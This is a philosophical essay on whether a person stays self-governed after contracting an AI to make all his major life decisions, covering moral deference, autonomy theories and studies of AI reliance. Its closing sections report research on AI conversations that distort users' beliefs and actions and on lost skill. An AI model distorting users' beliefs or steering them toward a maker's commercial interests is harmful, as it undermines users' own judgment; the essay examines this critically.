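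Joel might reply that he can start with decisions he can check. He could let the AI choose his phone plan, then his insurance, then his physiotherapist, and compare the results with what he would have chosen. He could also check parts of a larger recommendation. If the AI told him to move to Leeds, he could look up rents and job openings, and ask a friend who lives there about the rest. People come to trust doctors and accountants in much this way, and they avoid the circle because some of their evidence comes from sources other than the doctor or accountant.

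This is a good reply where the same ability explains success on both the questions Joel has checked and the ones he hasn't. An AI that accurately predicts the complications of knee operations will probably be useful on hip operations too. The reply is much weaker where values are in dispute. Suppose one cancer treatment would give Joel two more years of life but leave him constantly tired, while another would give him less time and more energy. Even if the AI predicted both results perfectly, that wouldn't show that it was good at weighing time against energy, and nothing that happened afterwards would show whether it had weighed them correctly.

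Two AIs with the same flawless record of prediction could still give Joel opposite advice. One gives great weight to family and tells him to stay near his sister, while the other gives great weight to achievement and tells him to move to Leeds. Their records give him no reason to prefer either one, so he would have to decide for himself whether family or achievement matters more, which is the kind of judgment he hoped to hand over. He could pick the AI whose values are closest to his own, and it might help him a great deal if his main trouble is failing to live by them. But it would be helping him pursue what he already values, without giving him better judgment about what to value.

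Zagzebski discusses a similar worry from the philosopher John Cottingham, that moral systems have developed through so many historical accidents that people's own reflection may be a poor guide to which moral authorities deserve trust. She replies that reflective people can still recognize wisdom in figures from other ages, such as Socrates and the Buddha, and that fallible humans can do no better than to trust the wisest among them and their own ability to identify those people. Joel can say much the same about the AI, but his position is weaker because nobody has yet seen how a whole life under an AI turns out, whereas people have argued about Socrates for more than two thousand years and have seen how generations of Buddhists have lived.

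### Deferring about right and wrong

Some of the decisions Joel would hand over are moral ones. For example, his sister asks him for a third loan, which she will probably gamble away. The AI correctly tells him that he ought to refuse, and he refuses simply because it told him to. Philosophers call this *moral deference*, and many find it troubling even though they see nothing wrong with taking a doctor's word about a drug.

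*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys several explanations. Perhaps nobody has moral knowledge, or people can't pass it on by telling one another, or relying on others damages a person's character. The explanation most closely associated with Hills is that people should try to gain and use *moral understanding*, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Joel doesn't have this. He couldn't explain his refusal to his sister, and he wouldn't know whether to refuse again if she needed the money for rent. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* (Altepeter) quotes Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", in contrast to someone who merely has access to one.

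In *Moral Deference*, Enoch argues that people are morally obliged, other things being equal, to minimize their risk of doing wrong, and that deferring to a moral expert is therefore sometimes admirable and even required. Suppose Joel manages a warehouse and has to dismiss one of two employees. He has a one in three chance of treating somebody unfairly if he decides alone, and a one in twenty chance if he follows an AI. If he insisted on working it out himself, he would be exposing his employees to a greater risk of unfair treatment for the sake of his own moral education, and they could reasonably object.

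Hills and Enoch disagree less than they appear to. Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that even if deferring is always somewhat worse than reaching the same knowledge oneself, it could still almost always be the right thing to do, because the risk of acting wrongly matters more. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, grants that testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, but doubts that they would understand more by ignoring it. If Joel had ignored the AI and lent his sister the money, he would have made the wrong decision and understood no better why he should refuse.

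Enoch seems to be right about the warehouse if Joel has good grounds for those odds, but Joel may lack such grounds for many moral questions. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to an equal rather than to an expert. If so, the suspicion should fade when someone has evidence that their adviser judges better. Joel might have some evidence of this at work, where the AI has read both personnel files carefully and he is friends with one of the employees. He would have much less if the question were how far his duty to his sister should limit his career, because equally well-informed advisers could disagree.

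Joel also has reason to limit how far he will follow any moral adviser. A review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her condition that a person's reason for adopting an authority's belief doesn't depend on what the belief is. That condition works well enough when the question is which drug is safer. But if the AI told Joel to frame an innocent colleague for theft, he should conclude that something had gone wrong with the AI. His own moral sense, however limited, is therefore one of the few checks he has on it.

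For this reason, the loss of understanding matters more over a lifetime than in a single case. Joel would lose little by deferring once about a loan. If he deferred on every hard moral question for thirty years, he might get so little practice that he could no longer recognize a bad verdict. The AI could reduce this danger by explaining its reasons, and Joel might learn more from its explanations than he had from his own mistakes. But even if he noticed a bad verdict, the contract would prevent him from overruling it.

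## Whether a life of chosen deference is still self-governed

Joel would sign the contract freely and after long thought. Afterwards the AI would make every major decision in his life, but only because he had chosen that arrangement. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in his position still governs himself.

Gerald Dworkin thought a person who chooses to defer could still be self-governed. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he held that people who want the restrictions of a monastery or an army are not less autonomous for that reason. A novice may want a life of prayer and know that she would sleep through the first service without a bell to wake her. The bell then helps her live as she wants to. But if she stays only because her family would disown her for leaving, the same bell is an imposition.

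Dworkin's view, like Frankfurt's, depends on how people regard what moves them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later stopped requiring people to identify with their desires, and said that autonomy involves the capacity to ask whether they do. Joel could keep asking himself this for the rest of his life. But he couldn't leave if he changed his mind, as a novice usually can when she no longer wants to live by the bell.

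The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the disagreement using two kinds of independence. People have *procedural* independence if they form their preferences without manipulation or other distorting pressure, whatever they end up preferring. *Substantive* independence also requires that they not live under other people's control. Those who think procedural independence is enough for autonomy object that the stricter requirement counts only the ways of life that a particular outlook approves of as autonomous. Their opponents reply that a purely procedural account misses much of what people value in autonomy.

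### Patricius and the limits of a request

Stump's essay on Frankfurt describes a case in which someone else changes a man's will and leaves it freer than before. Stump names the man Patricius, after Saint Augustine's father, and imagines him as a Christian who beats his wife, Monica. Patricius believes that this is wrong and wants his desire not to hit her to determine what he does, but in a rage he hits her anyway. He is sorry afterwards, concludes that he can't stop by his own efforts, and prays for God to change his will.

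If God does so, Patricius has the will he wants because he wanted it. He therefore meets all of Stump's conditions for free will, which he failed to do before. Stump contrasts him with a man who wants to stay in a room because scientists have put a device in his brain. In both cases someone else produces the man's will, but the scientists do it to suit themselves.

A request also limits what the helper may change. Augustine wrote that when he prayed for chastity he silently added "But not yet." Stump argues that if God had made him chaste immediately, God would have gone against Augustine's second-order desire and undermined his free will. In answer to a half-hearted prayer, God can strengthen the better desire only as far as the prayer warrants, so Stump expects this kind of moral improvement to be slow.

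Patricius names the desire he wants strengthened, whereas Joel asks for whatever the AI judges best, which he can't know in advance. Suppose it tells him to move to Leeds. Joel wants to act on his desire to follow good advice, but he also wants to act on his loyalty to his sister, who needs him nearby. Stump holds that people whose second-order desires conflict in this way can't act with free will, whichever desire they follow. Patricius is less likely to have this problem, because he chose the change himself.

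Joel's contract also doesn't give him a new will. If he still longs to stay with his sister but has to go to Leeds, he is like Patricius would be if his neighbors tied his hands to stop him from hitting Monica. Protecting her would be a very good reason to tie them, but Patricius would still want to hit her.

Joel could make requests more like the one in the prayer. He might ask the AI to help him stop quarreling with his doctors, or to run his finances now but leave the question of Leeds until his sister has found work. Stump's account would support an AI that kept to those terms and stopped when he asked it to, but the contract he has been offered does not let him postpone any part of the arrangement.

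### The Deferential Wife

Much of the debate about chosen deference concerns the Deferential Wife, a character the philosopher Thomas Hill invented in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She doesn't do this in return for his deference in other matters. She tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

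Many people feel that she isn't fully self-governing, but it is hard to explain why. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, supposes that nobody has threatened her and that she isn't making the best of bad options. He admits that this is unrealistic, since many women accept unequal marriages because the alternatives are worse. But without the assumption, threats or bad options could easily explain her lack of freedom, and we would learn nothing about deference itself.

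She can count as autonomous on procedural accounts. She may have thought hard about her marriage and endorsed it, and she seems wholehearted in the way Frankfurt requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports that the philosopher Marilyn Friedman accepts this result even for some women who stay with abusive husbands. If a woman's religious view of marriage is what she really cares about, she may knowingly rank her future autonomy below it. Friedman adds that autonomy comes in degrees, and that such a woman reaches the threshold but is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

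Hill thought the wife was making a moral mistake, because she failed to respect herself as her husband's equal. That may well be true, but Garnett doubts that it explains a lack of self-government. People, like countries, can govern themselves badly. Anyone who says that false values make the wife less autonomous still has to explain how being wrong about her own importance amounts to being ruled.

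Garnett also rejects the other obvious explanation, that the wife's deference doesn't come from her true self, because people are so varied that almost any attitude could be central to someone. She might value her deference, think it justified and have learned it from the same people who taught her to be honest, so no test of what belongs to her true self will reliably exclude it.

### Actual independence

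Marina Oshana avoids both explanations by looking at the wife's circumstances. She holds that people are autonomous only if they actually have power and authority over the important matters in their lives. The Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

Oshana gives the starker example of Taliban Woman, who is not allowed to support herself, travel without a male relative's permission or have legal custody of her children, and who is harshly punished for any show of independence. She may sincerely approve of all this. Oshana denies that her approval makes her autonomous, because she can pursue her plans only as long as other people allow it. Conversely, a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to his cell is autonomous if he can now run his own life.

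On this view, Joel governs himself before he signs, despite longing not to, and stops once the contract takes effect, even though he then has what he wanted. He might still choose his own friends and books, but Oshana is describing a whole life, and the AI would control his work, money, medical care and home.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several objections to Oshana's account of autonomy. John Christman argues that it builds an egalitarian ideal into the meaning of autonomy. Diana Meyers points out that some people thrive on defying the rules that confine them. Others think it disrespectful to tell a thoughtful woman that she isn't autonomous when she has decided for herself what matters in her life.

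The last objection has less force against Joel's case than it might seem. A friend who said Joel had given up control of his career would be describing the contract accurately. It would be disrespectful to add that Joel couldn't have known what he was doing, or that someone should overrule him for his own good, but neither claim follows from that description.

### Being ready to answer

Andrea Westlund looks instead at how deferential people respond to questions. Suppose a neighbor asks the Deferential Wife why she is giving up her friends to move again. She might try to explain why she thinks a wife should do this, or she might treat it as a question for her husband. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) calls the second kind of deference "deep" and thinks it undermines autonomy.

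On this account, autonomous people hold themselves answerable for the commitments that guide what they do. They feel that they owe a response to anyone who challenges those commitments, at least when the challenge is legitimate. A deeply deferential person may be able to weigh objections and defend a position, but she doesn't feel that she owes anyone a response. An autonomous person needn't win the argument, but she has to be open to the possibility that she can't defend her commitment. Someone who has never been challenged can also be autonomous, if she would respond in this way.

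Westlund allows that a highly deferential person can be autonomous. She compares two imaginary fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. One will listen and reply to critics even if they don't persuade her, and the other won't. Westlund considers only the first autonomous. Others object that this test is too weak, because a woman who has thoroughly absorbed an oppressive ideal may defend it with great confidence. Westlund's partial reply is that too much confidence can also stop a person from being answerable, since she no longer takes seriously the thought that she might be wrong.

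Joel could pass this test. When his sister asks why he is moving to Leeds, he might say, "The AI decided, so ask the AI." If he thought it wasn't his job to explain further, that would be deep deference. But he might admit that he can't assess the decision, explain why he thinks the AI judges better than he does, and ask her to tell him if she sees a mistake in his reasoning. He would then be answering for his commitment to defer, even though he couldn't answer for each thing the AI told him to do.

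Now suppose Joel's sister persuades him that the AI has misjudged. He moves to Leeds anyway, because he has signed. He would still seem to count as autonomous on Westlund's account, which concerns a person's attitude toward their own commitments. But his answers would no longer affect where he lived, and Oshana would say he has lost that control.

The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie suggests such accounts describe different parts of autonomy. *Self-determination* is having the external opportunities to make important decisions and carry them out, *self-governance* is having the skills and capacities to do so, and *self-authorization* is regarding oneself as entitled to do so. The contract removes self-determination from most of Joel's life. He could keep self-governance, though his skills might fade with disuse, and he could keep self-authorization if he still thought of himself as someone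 who should have reasons for how he lives. This seems to describe him more fairly than a plain yes or no.

One might still worry about Joel's decision to sign. The dissertation *Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife* describes a friend of the wife who autonomously commits herself to deferring to her own husband in every part of their life together. It defends Westlund's account of why the wife isn't autonomous, but concludes that anyone who cares about autonomy should also be concerned about the friend, because of what her commitment binds her to. Joel is more like the friend, since he has thought about what he is giving up.

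### Deferring to what someone wants

Garnett offers a different explanation of what the wife lacks. Part of being self-ruled is not being ruled by others, so he asks whether somebody else is in charge of her, rather than whether her real self is. He thinks her attitudes can put her under her husband's rule even if they are entirely her own and the husband never forces her to do anything.

The attitude here is *practical deference*, the tendency to treat another person's wanting something as an especially weighty reason, in itself, to bring it about, whatever it is. If the wife's husband wanted the Hendersons to come to dinner, she would invite them, and she would have just as strong a reason to invite his old rowing club if he wanted that instead. She isn't relying on him to know which guests would be better company.

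Garnett says the reason must be *especially* weighty because some moral theories give everyone's desires a little weight. A person who followed such a theory wouldn't be deferring to anyone in particular. *A* can also be an organization, so a loyal employee could defer to a company in this sense.

The wife is partly like someone facing a robber. A robber who says "your money or your life" gives his victim a strong reason to hand over her purse. The threat would give her an equally strong reason to obey if he demanded her ring or told her to stand on one leg. The wife herself gives her husband's wishes this kind of weight, without any threat. Garnett concludes that she puts herself under a kind of outside rule.

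Love doesn't have to work like this. Garnett imagines a woman whose elderly father wants to move in with her, although his needs are so complex that a good care home would be better for him. If she acts out of care, she will do what is in his interests and may refuse, whereas if she is obedient, she will take him in because he wants it, even if she knows it will be bad for him. His wishes still matter to a caring daughter, since a refusal might hurt him badly, but they matter as part of what is good for him.

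### The doctor with a grudge

Following an expert can look like practical deference, because a patient may take whatever medicine the doctor prescribes. Garnett distinguishes the two with the example of a doctor who strongly recommends medicine X and is then called away from her desk. Her patient sees an open email on her screen in which she admits to a long-standing grudge against him. She wants him to take X because it will harm him, and she thinks Y would be best for his condition.

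If the patient still trusts her medical knowledge, he should take Y. This shows that he was following her judgment all along, and that her wishes mattered only because he assumed they agreed with it. In a milder version, the doctor openly says X would be better for him, but she would very much like him to take Y. A patient who takes Y just because she wants it is deferring to her will.

Joel wants to follow the AI's judgment rather than its wishes, so Garnett's account of the Deferential Wife doesn't automatically apply to him.

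That isn't enough to show that Joel would remain autonomous. Garnett claims only that practical deference is *sufficient* to reduce a person's autonomy, and he says that deferring to someone's judgment can sometimes undermine it too. Joel most needs to know when that happens, but Garnett leaves this to a theory of testimony, which he doesn't offer.

The doctor case suggests part of an answer. Once the patient has read the email, he can take Y, find another doctor or go home. Someone who follows an expert's judgment on these terms can stop taking the expert's advice when it differs from her judgment. If the patient had signed a contract to swallow whatever the doctor prescribed, he would have to take X. He would still be disposed to follow only her judgment, but what he actually did would depend on her will.

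### Choosing a life with less autonomy in it

Garnett considers the reply that the wife must be autonomous because she chose her way of life. He imagines a woman who has always dreamed of serving her country. She enlists in wartime and goes to a combat zone, where she must obey orders and can't leave, because the army shoots deserters. She has very little control over her days, but she is living the life she wanted and chose.

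Borrowing terms from Clare Chambers, Garnett says the soldier has *second-order autonomy*, because she chose the military life herself, but lacks *first-order autonomy* within it. These orders differ from Frankfurt's because they separate choosing a way of life from making choices within it.

The Deferential Wife also has second-order autonomy. She could set her husband's wishes aside at any time and decide for other reasons, but she freely chooses not to. Yet each time she does what he wants because he wants it, she loses some first-order autonomy. Garnett concludes that a person can autonomously choose a life with less autonomy in it. The choice may deserve the same respect as other people's free choices, even though the person still loses some autonomy by making it.

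He illustrates the loss with a young man who dreams of being an architect. The man's father tells him to take over the family farm, and he obeys because he thinks a son should. He never decides that he was wrong to obey, but he often thinks about the buildings he would have designed. Because he chose freely to obey, he had more control over his life than if his father had forced him onto the farm at gunpoint, but his father still determined his career.

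Garnett compares this to a novelist who decides to use someone else's plot. The decision is hers, and she has the final say over the book, but she is less fully its author than if she had made up the plot herself. A deferential life is partly "ghost-written" in the same way. A person needs both kinds of autonomy to be fully the author of their life. Garnett thinks lacking either makes a life worse in one respect, though some deferential lives may be better overall than some independent ones.

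This fits Joel better than Dworkin's view or Oshana's alone. Dworkin is right that wanting a restricted life makes a difference, since Joel would be in a much worse position if his sister had signed for him. Oshana is right that wanting the restrictions doesn't remove them. If Joel signs, he makes one very large choice about his life and gives up nearly all the other large ones.

Joel would also be more like the soldier than the wife. The wife chooses to defer again at every dinner party, and could stop. Joel would have second-order autonomy on the day he signed, but no chance to choose his way of life after that. Garnett says in passing that someone who believes he ought to sell himself into servitude tomorrow may still be self-governed today, which Joel could claim on the eve of signing but not ten years later.

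In his paper, Garnett makes the harder claim that people who want to live under someone else's direction fall short of self-authorship whatever happens. If they succeed, someone else runs their lives, and if they fail, they have to run their own lives when they don't want to. The second half seems overstated. A man who wants orders and can't get any may be unhappy, but he still decides where to live and what to do, and in time he might come to like deciding for himself.

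### A will copied from someone else's

Frankfurt's critics worried that each desire would need a higher one behind it. Wieland's worry in *The Abnegated Self* is that a person's higher desires might be no more her own than her lower ones. Suppose a woman wants whatever her husband wants. She also wants to have these desires, and accepts reasons for them exactly when he does. Her higher desires endorse her lower ones, but they all follow his. Wieland says that such a woman has *abnegated* her self to her husband.

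Other familiar tests don't detect this either. Her reasons fit her desires, because his do. She can tell a continuous story about her life if he can tell one about his, and their friends may treat her as a person with views. But Wieland argues that none of this starts with her. A strong self has to put its reasons, desires and history together from its own point of view.

People can lose themselves in this way through social pressure or another person's domination, but they can also do it willingly. Wieland mentions a worker who gives up his desires so that an overbearing workplace can't threaten them, and believers who regard themselves as mere vehicles for God's will. Wieland allows that such people may be content, perhaps more content than people who set their own goals and fail to reach them.

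Everyone relies on others for many beliefs and some desires, so doing so doesn't always mean giving up self-government. Joel might learn from the AI that he enjoys teaching, try it and find his own reasons to continue. A teacher or a sister could have helped him the same way. But suppose he asked the AI which career to want, which reasons to find convincing and whether he should be glad about the answer. If the AI then changed its answer and Joel's enthusiasm changed with it the same afternoon, his approval would add nothing to the AI's judgment.

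Joel's wish for guidance can be his own before he signs, because he reached it by reviewing his decisions and finding them poor. That wish doesn't require him to copy the AI's values, and he could keep his own opinion of everything it told him to do. The danger is that he might stop forming opinions because they no longer affected anything.

Even then, other people wouldn't necessarily be justified in ignoring what he said he wanted. Wieland describes a woman who asks for a medical procedure only because her husband wants her to have it. Nobody can know what she would have wanted if she had developed a self of her own, and anyone who guessed would be imposing another person's wishes on her. Wieland would respect the request, though she admits this answer is unsatisfying, because treating people as though their wills were their own helps create the conditions for their wills to become their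 own.

### Whose will would Joel be following?

Even if the AI has no desires, Joel could be under the will of the company that built it and presumably maintains it. Suppose Joel needs treatment for his back. The AI judges that a clinic in the next town would be best for him, but the company has instructed it to send people to a clinic that pays for referrals. Because the AI is honest, it tells Joel all this when he asks.

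Joel is now in the position of the patient who read the email. If he wanted to follow the AI's judgment, he should go to the next town. But under the contract the AI's decision stands, so he goes to the clinic that pays. The company's wishes determine what he does, although he has never wanted to obey it. An AI with desires of its own would raise the same problem. The contract would need to guarantee that the AI's decisions followed its honest judgment of what is good for him, and Joel would need a way to enforce that guarantee.

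Even with that guarantee, judgment and will are harder to separate over a whole life than in a clinic. The doctor and her patient agree that the aim is to treat his condition, so her opinion about X and Y can be judged against that aim. When the AI tells Joel to put his career before his sister, it relies on some view of how much each matters. If its makers chose that view, perhaps because they admire ambitious people, then Joel is following their preference about how to live, presented as a judgment about what is best. They might be right about ambition, but the AI's track record couldn't show that they are.

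Joel could try to avoid outside rule by picking an AI that shares his values. Garnett describes a similar case, in which a woman has always wanted a grand house, Chanel clothes and a conservative marriage. She marries a man who wants her to live that way, and she seems to obey him in everything. But if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would find another husband. Garnett calls this *pseudo-deference*, because her own plan explains her choices. An AI that Joel selected for its agreement with him, and could replace, would be more like an employee and would pose little threat to his self-government, but his contract doesn't let him replace the AI.

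At the other extreme, an AI might try only to satisfy Joel's desires while Joel tried only to do what the AI wanted. Neither could then form a first desire. Garnett notes the same problem for two people who defer completely to each other. At least one of them needs a desire that doesn't depend on the other's.

Joel may also find it hard to tell which kind of deference he is practicing. Garnett describes people who give plausible independent reasons for what they do but actually do it because someone else wants it. Sometimes the other person has supplied the reasons. An AI could give Joel excellent reasons for every move, and he could repeat them to his sister in good faith. She would learn more by watching him over several years. If he always found reasons for whatever the AI wanted, and her objections never affected what he thought, he would probably be deferring to its will, whatever he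 believed about its judgment.

Perhaps the AI's decisions don't express anyone's will. Its makers might have no view about Joel's career, and its priorities might be an accident of how they trained it. Then nobody would be ruling Joel, and Garnett's explanation of the wife's lost autonomy would not apply to him. But a novelist who took her plot from a random generator would not be fully its author either. Being free of other people's rule seems to be only part of directing one's own life.

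### What Joel keeps and what he loses

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two things people may mean by autonomy, *sovereignty* and *non-alienation*. Roughly, a person has sovereignty over a matter if they have the last word on it, and is not alienated from what happens if it accords with their own deep commitments.

Sovereignty and non-alienation don't always occur together. Suppose Joel arrives at a hospital unconscious, and the doctors give him the treatment he would have chosen. He exercised no sovereignty because he had no say, but he needn't feel alienated from what they did. Enoch uses this distinction to explain how consent that a person would have given, but never gave, can sometimes matter morally. In the opposite case, a man makes the final decision about his career and takes a job he despises. He has exercised sovereignty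 but may be thoroughly alienated from the result.

Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, assumes that, other things being equal, a life is better if the person's own values and choices have shaped it to a considerable extent. Under the contract, Joel's values might continue to shape his life, but his choices mostly wouldn't, because he would have used his sovereignty to give it up. The case for calling his life self-governed would be much stronger if he could cancel the contract, since he would then keep final authority over his life even if he never used it.

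Joel could hope to keep non-alienation if the AI based its decisions on what he cares about. It might send him to a job he would love but would have been too timid to apply for. But he also wants the AI to use better judgment than his own, and this may lead it away from his present values. If it thinks he cares too much about his sister, it can follow his values and leave what it considers a mistake uncorrected, or it can correct the mistake and give him a life that doesn't fit one of his deepest attachments.

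Joel might answer that guidance is his deepest commitment, so even a decision against his sister would fit who he is. A monk who obeys an order he dislikes can say something similar, and for some monks it is surely true. Mara could never say this, because she would not only lose the final say but also live in a way she rejects. Joel avoids this second loss only while he still values being guided. If he came to want the final say back, he would be in Mara's position, and the contract would still bind him.

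## Whether the preference is one's own and would last

Joel's wish for guidance can spare him a loss like Mara's only if it lasts, and signing expresses his will only if the wish is really his. People often vouch for a preference by calling it stable or considered, but neither quality shows much on its own. A man may have wanted since childhood to take over his father's butcher shop without ever asking himself why. A woman may spend a weekend thinking carefully about joining a convent, with every relevant fact available, and lose interest within days.

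A preference can also be stable for a bad reason. Perhaps Joel has wanted guidance for eight years because nobody let him decide anything important in that time. And if he made up his mind in long conversations with the AI, then however carefully he thought, he may have weighed little except the considerations it mentioned. So it matters how he and Mara formed their wishes and why those wishes have lasted.

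### Learning where a wish came from

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test that looks at a desire's history. Mele, in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out the conditions under which Christman thinks a person is autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. The person did not resist the desire's development when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. The lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
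3. The reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Suppose Joel traces his wish to a manager who spent six years making him redo every decision. He came to want guidance because he believed he was incompetent, and he would have fought that belief if he had noticed it forming. His wish then fails the test. But he might instead trace it to his review of the five apartments he rented, and find nothing to object to. Or he might discover that for a year, whenever he hesitated, an AI assistant had truthfully remarked that many people find it restful to leave such things to an AI. Joel might not mind this, or he might feel manipulated.

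Mara's wish needs the same scrutiny. Her father praised her when she mended her bicycle alone and went quiet when she asked for help. She may be grateful for that, but she may also find that much of her independence is pride, and that she refused her brother's good advice for years because she couldn't bear to owe him anything. If she would have resisted becoming so proud, there is reason to doubt that part of her wish is her own, too.

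The person who applies the test was shaped by the history they are judging. Parents who teach a girl to obey can also teach her that they were right to do so, and she will then see no reason to resist how she was raised. Christman's second condition should exclude her case, but applying it requires knowing which influences inhibit reflection and which merely supply the ideas a person reflects with.

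A person's discomfort with a motive doesn't prove that the motive isn't her own, either. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories of autonomy based on endorsement, or on the absence of alienation, have trouble with some people whose alienation is authentic. Mara could be uncomfortable with her pride and still really be a proud person who wants to run her own life.

### Values that arrive overnight

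Mele's best-known case, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean hires brainwashers, who study Ann's values and secretly give Beth the same ones overnight. Beth wakes up surprised by her new devotion to work, reflects on it, and endorses it completely.

Mele thinks that Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's isn't, although their present attitudes match, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her own values. Frankfurt took the opposite view, that if people identify with what moves them, it doesn't matter how they came to be that way. If he is right, neither Mara nor Joel needs to investigate their past. But if people learned that somebody had installed their deepest wish overnight, few would be reassured by how much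 they liked it.

The case also shows that Christman's question can have two answers, because Beth would have resisted the intervention the night before but might be delighted by it the next morning. Christman asks how she would have responded to the desire as it developed, which points to the earlier answer. That seems the better choice, since otherwise a desire instilled by thorough enough brainwashing would always pass the test.

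Nobody has brainwashed Joel, but influence comes in degrees. An AI that gives him arguments leaves him free to reject them, whereas one that learns he gives in most easily after eleven at night, and raises the subject then, bypasses some of his judgment. Mara's early lessons bypassed hers as well, because a small child can't assess the values she is taught. Unlike Beth, Mara has since had decades to revise those values.

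### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*. On his account, as described in *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015), when people's options shrink, their preferences subconsciously shift to fit what is left. To others, and perhaps to the people themselves, this looks just like putting up with a poor situation. A runner with a ruined knee who deliberately takes up swimming is different, because she knows what she has lost and why she is changing.

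Joel might have applied for four jobs running a team, been rejected for all of them, and soon decided that being in charge is overrated. Mara might have had nobody to ask for advice when she was eighteen, and come to look down on people who rely on others. Her love of independence would then be as much a case of sour grapes as his love of guidance.

One way to check is to let each of them try the option they have lacked. A friend could put Joel in charge of a small workshop for six months. If the work went well and he still wanted guidance, discouragement would be a poor explanation of his wish. Mara could spend the same six months consulting an aunt who gives excellent advice and never gloats. The check works only before they sign, because afterwards both would have very few options, and on Elster's account people in that position tend to become content with what they have.

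### What using AI does to values and judgment

The largest body of evidence on how people hand value judgments to AI comes from *Who's in Charge?*, whose researchers worked partly at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The paper calls people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. Neither deferring nor losing a skill counts in itself, so a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered by this definition. Joel's contract would be disempowering only if it distorted his beliefs, value judgments or actions.

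A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. In a severe case involving values, a user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI and might say they trust only its ethical guidance. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the classifications were within one level of the human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

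Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and the rates for value judgments and actions were lower, though each was above one in 10,000. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. So people hand over judgment most often on questions where an AI's track record is least informative.

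The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. About 0.05 percent of conversations showed a user adopting a distorted belief, and about 0.02 percent showed one acting against their own values. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no user in this sample whose value judgments had clearly become inauthentic. But their method could detect this only if the user recognized the change and mentioned it in the same conversation, which someone whose values had really shifted would be unlikely to do.

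Users' ratings are the most troubling finding for anyone who hopes to rely on approval. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the ones with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had already acted against their values or made inauthentic judgments, and many of those users had expressed regret. People seem to withdraw their approval when they notice that something has gone wrong, but they may fail to notice it.

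None of this shows how a person's values change over years, because the researchers studied each conversation in isolation. They found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the users, the models or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed. There is more direct evidence about single judgments. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgments even though the advice was inconsistent. That should worry Joel, because if people follow an adviser that contradicts itself, they can't all be responding to its better judgment.

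### Lost skill and misplaced confidence

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that self-government requires competence as well as authentic values. They cite research in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers as they relied more on AI, and doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. They don't think every such loss matters, since a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may produce better programs with an AI than before. Losing the ability to make decisions seems worse to them, because people need that ability to tell when to overrule the AI.

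Much of the older evidence is correlational, but recent experiments randomly assigned people to use AI or work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. Those who had used the AI solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while those who never had it solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

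That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank to 71 against 77 percent but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10 against 7 percent, was not significant.

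How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Participants who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people with no AI. The groups had done similarly on the first test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so some other difference between them could explain the result. Joel's contract resembles asking for answers. The loss might be smaller if the AI explained each decision and had him work through it first.

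The effect also appears over longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to an AI model raised their math practice scores by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without the model, by 17 percent.

Solving fraction problems is very different from deciding whether to marry or move to Leeds. The participants in Liu's first experiment also had nothing to gain by getting the last three problems right, and some may have been annoyed that the assistant had gone. Still, the results lend some support to the worry that Joel's judgment would weaken over decades without practice.

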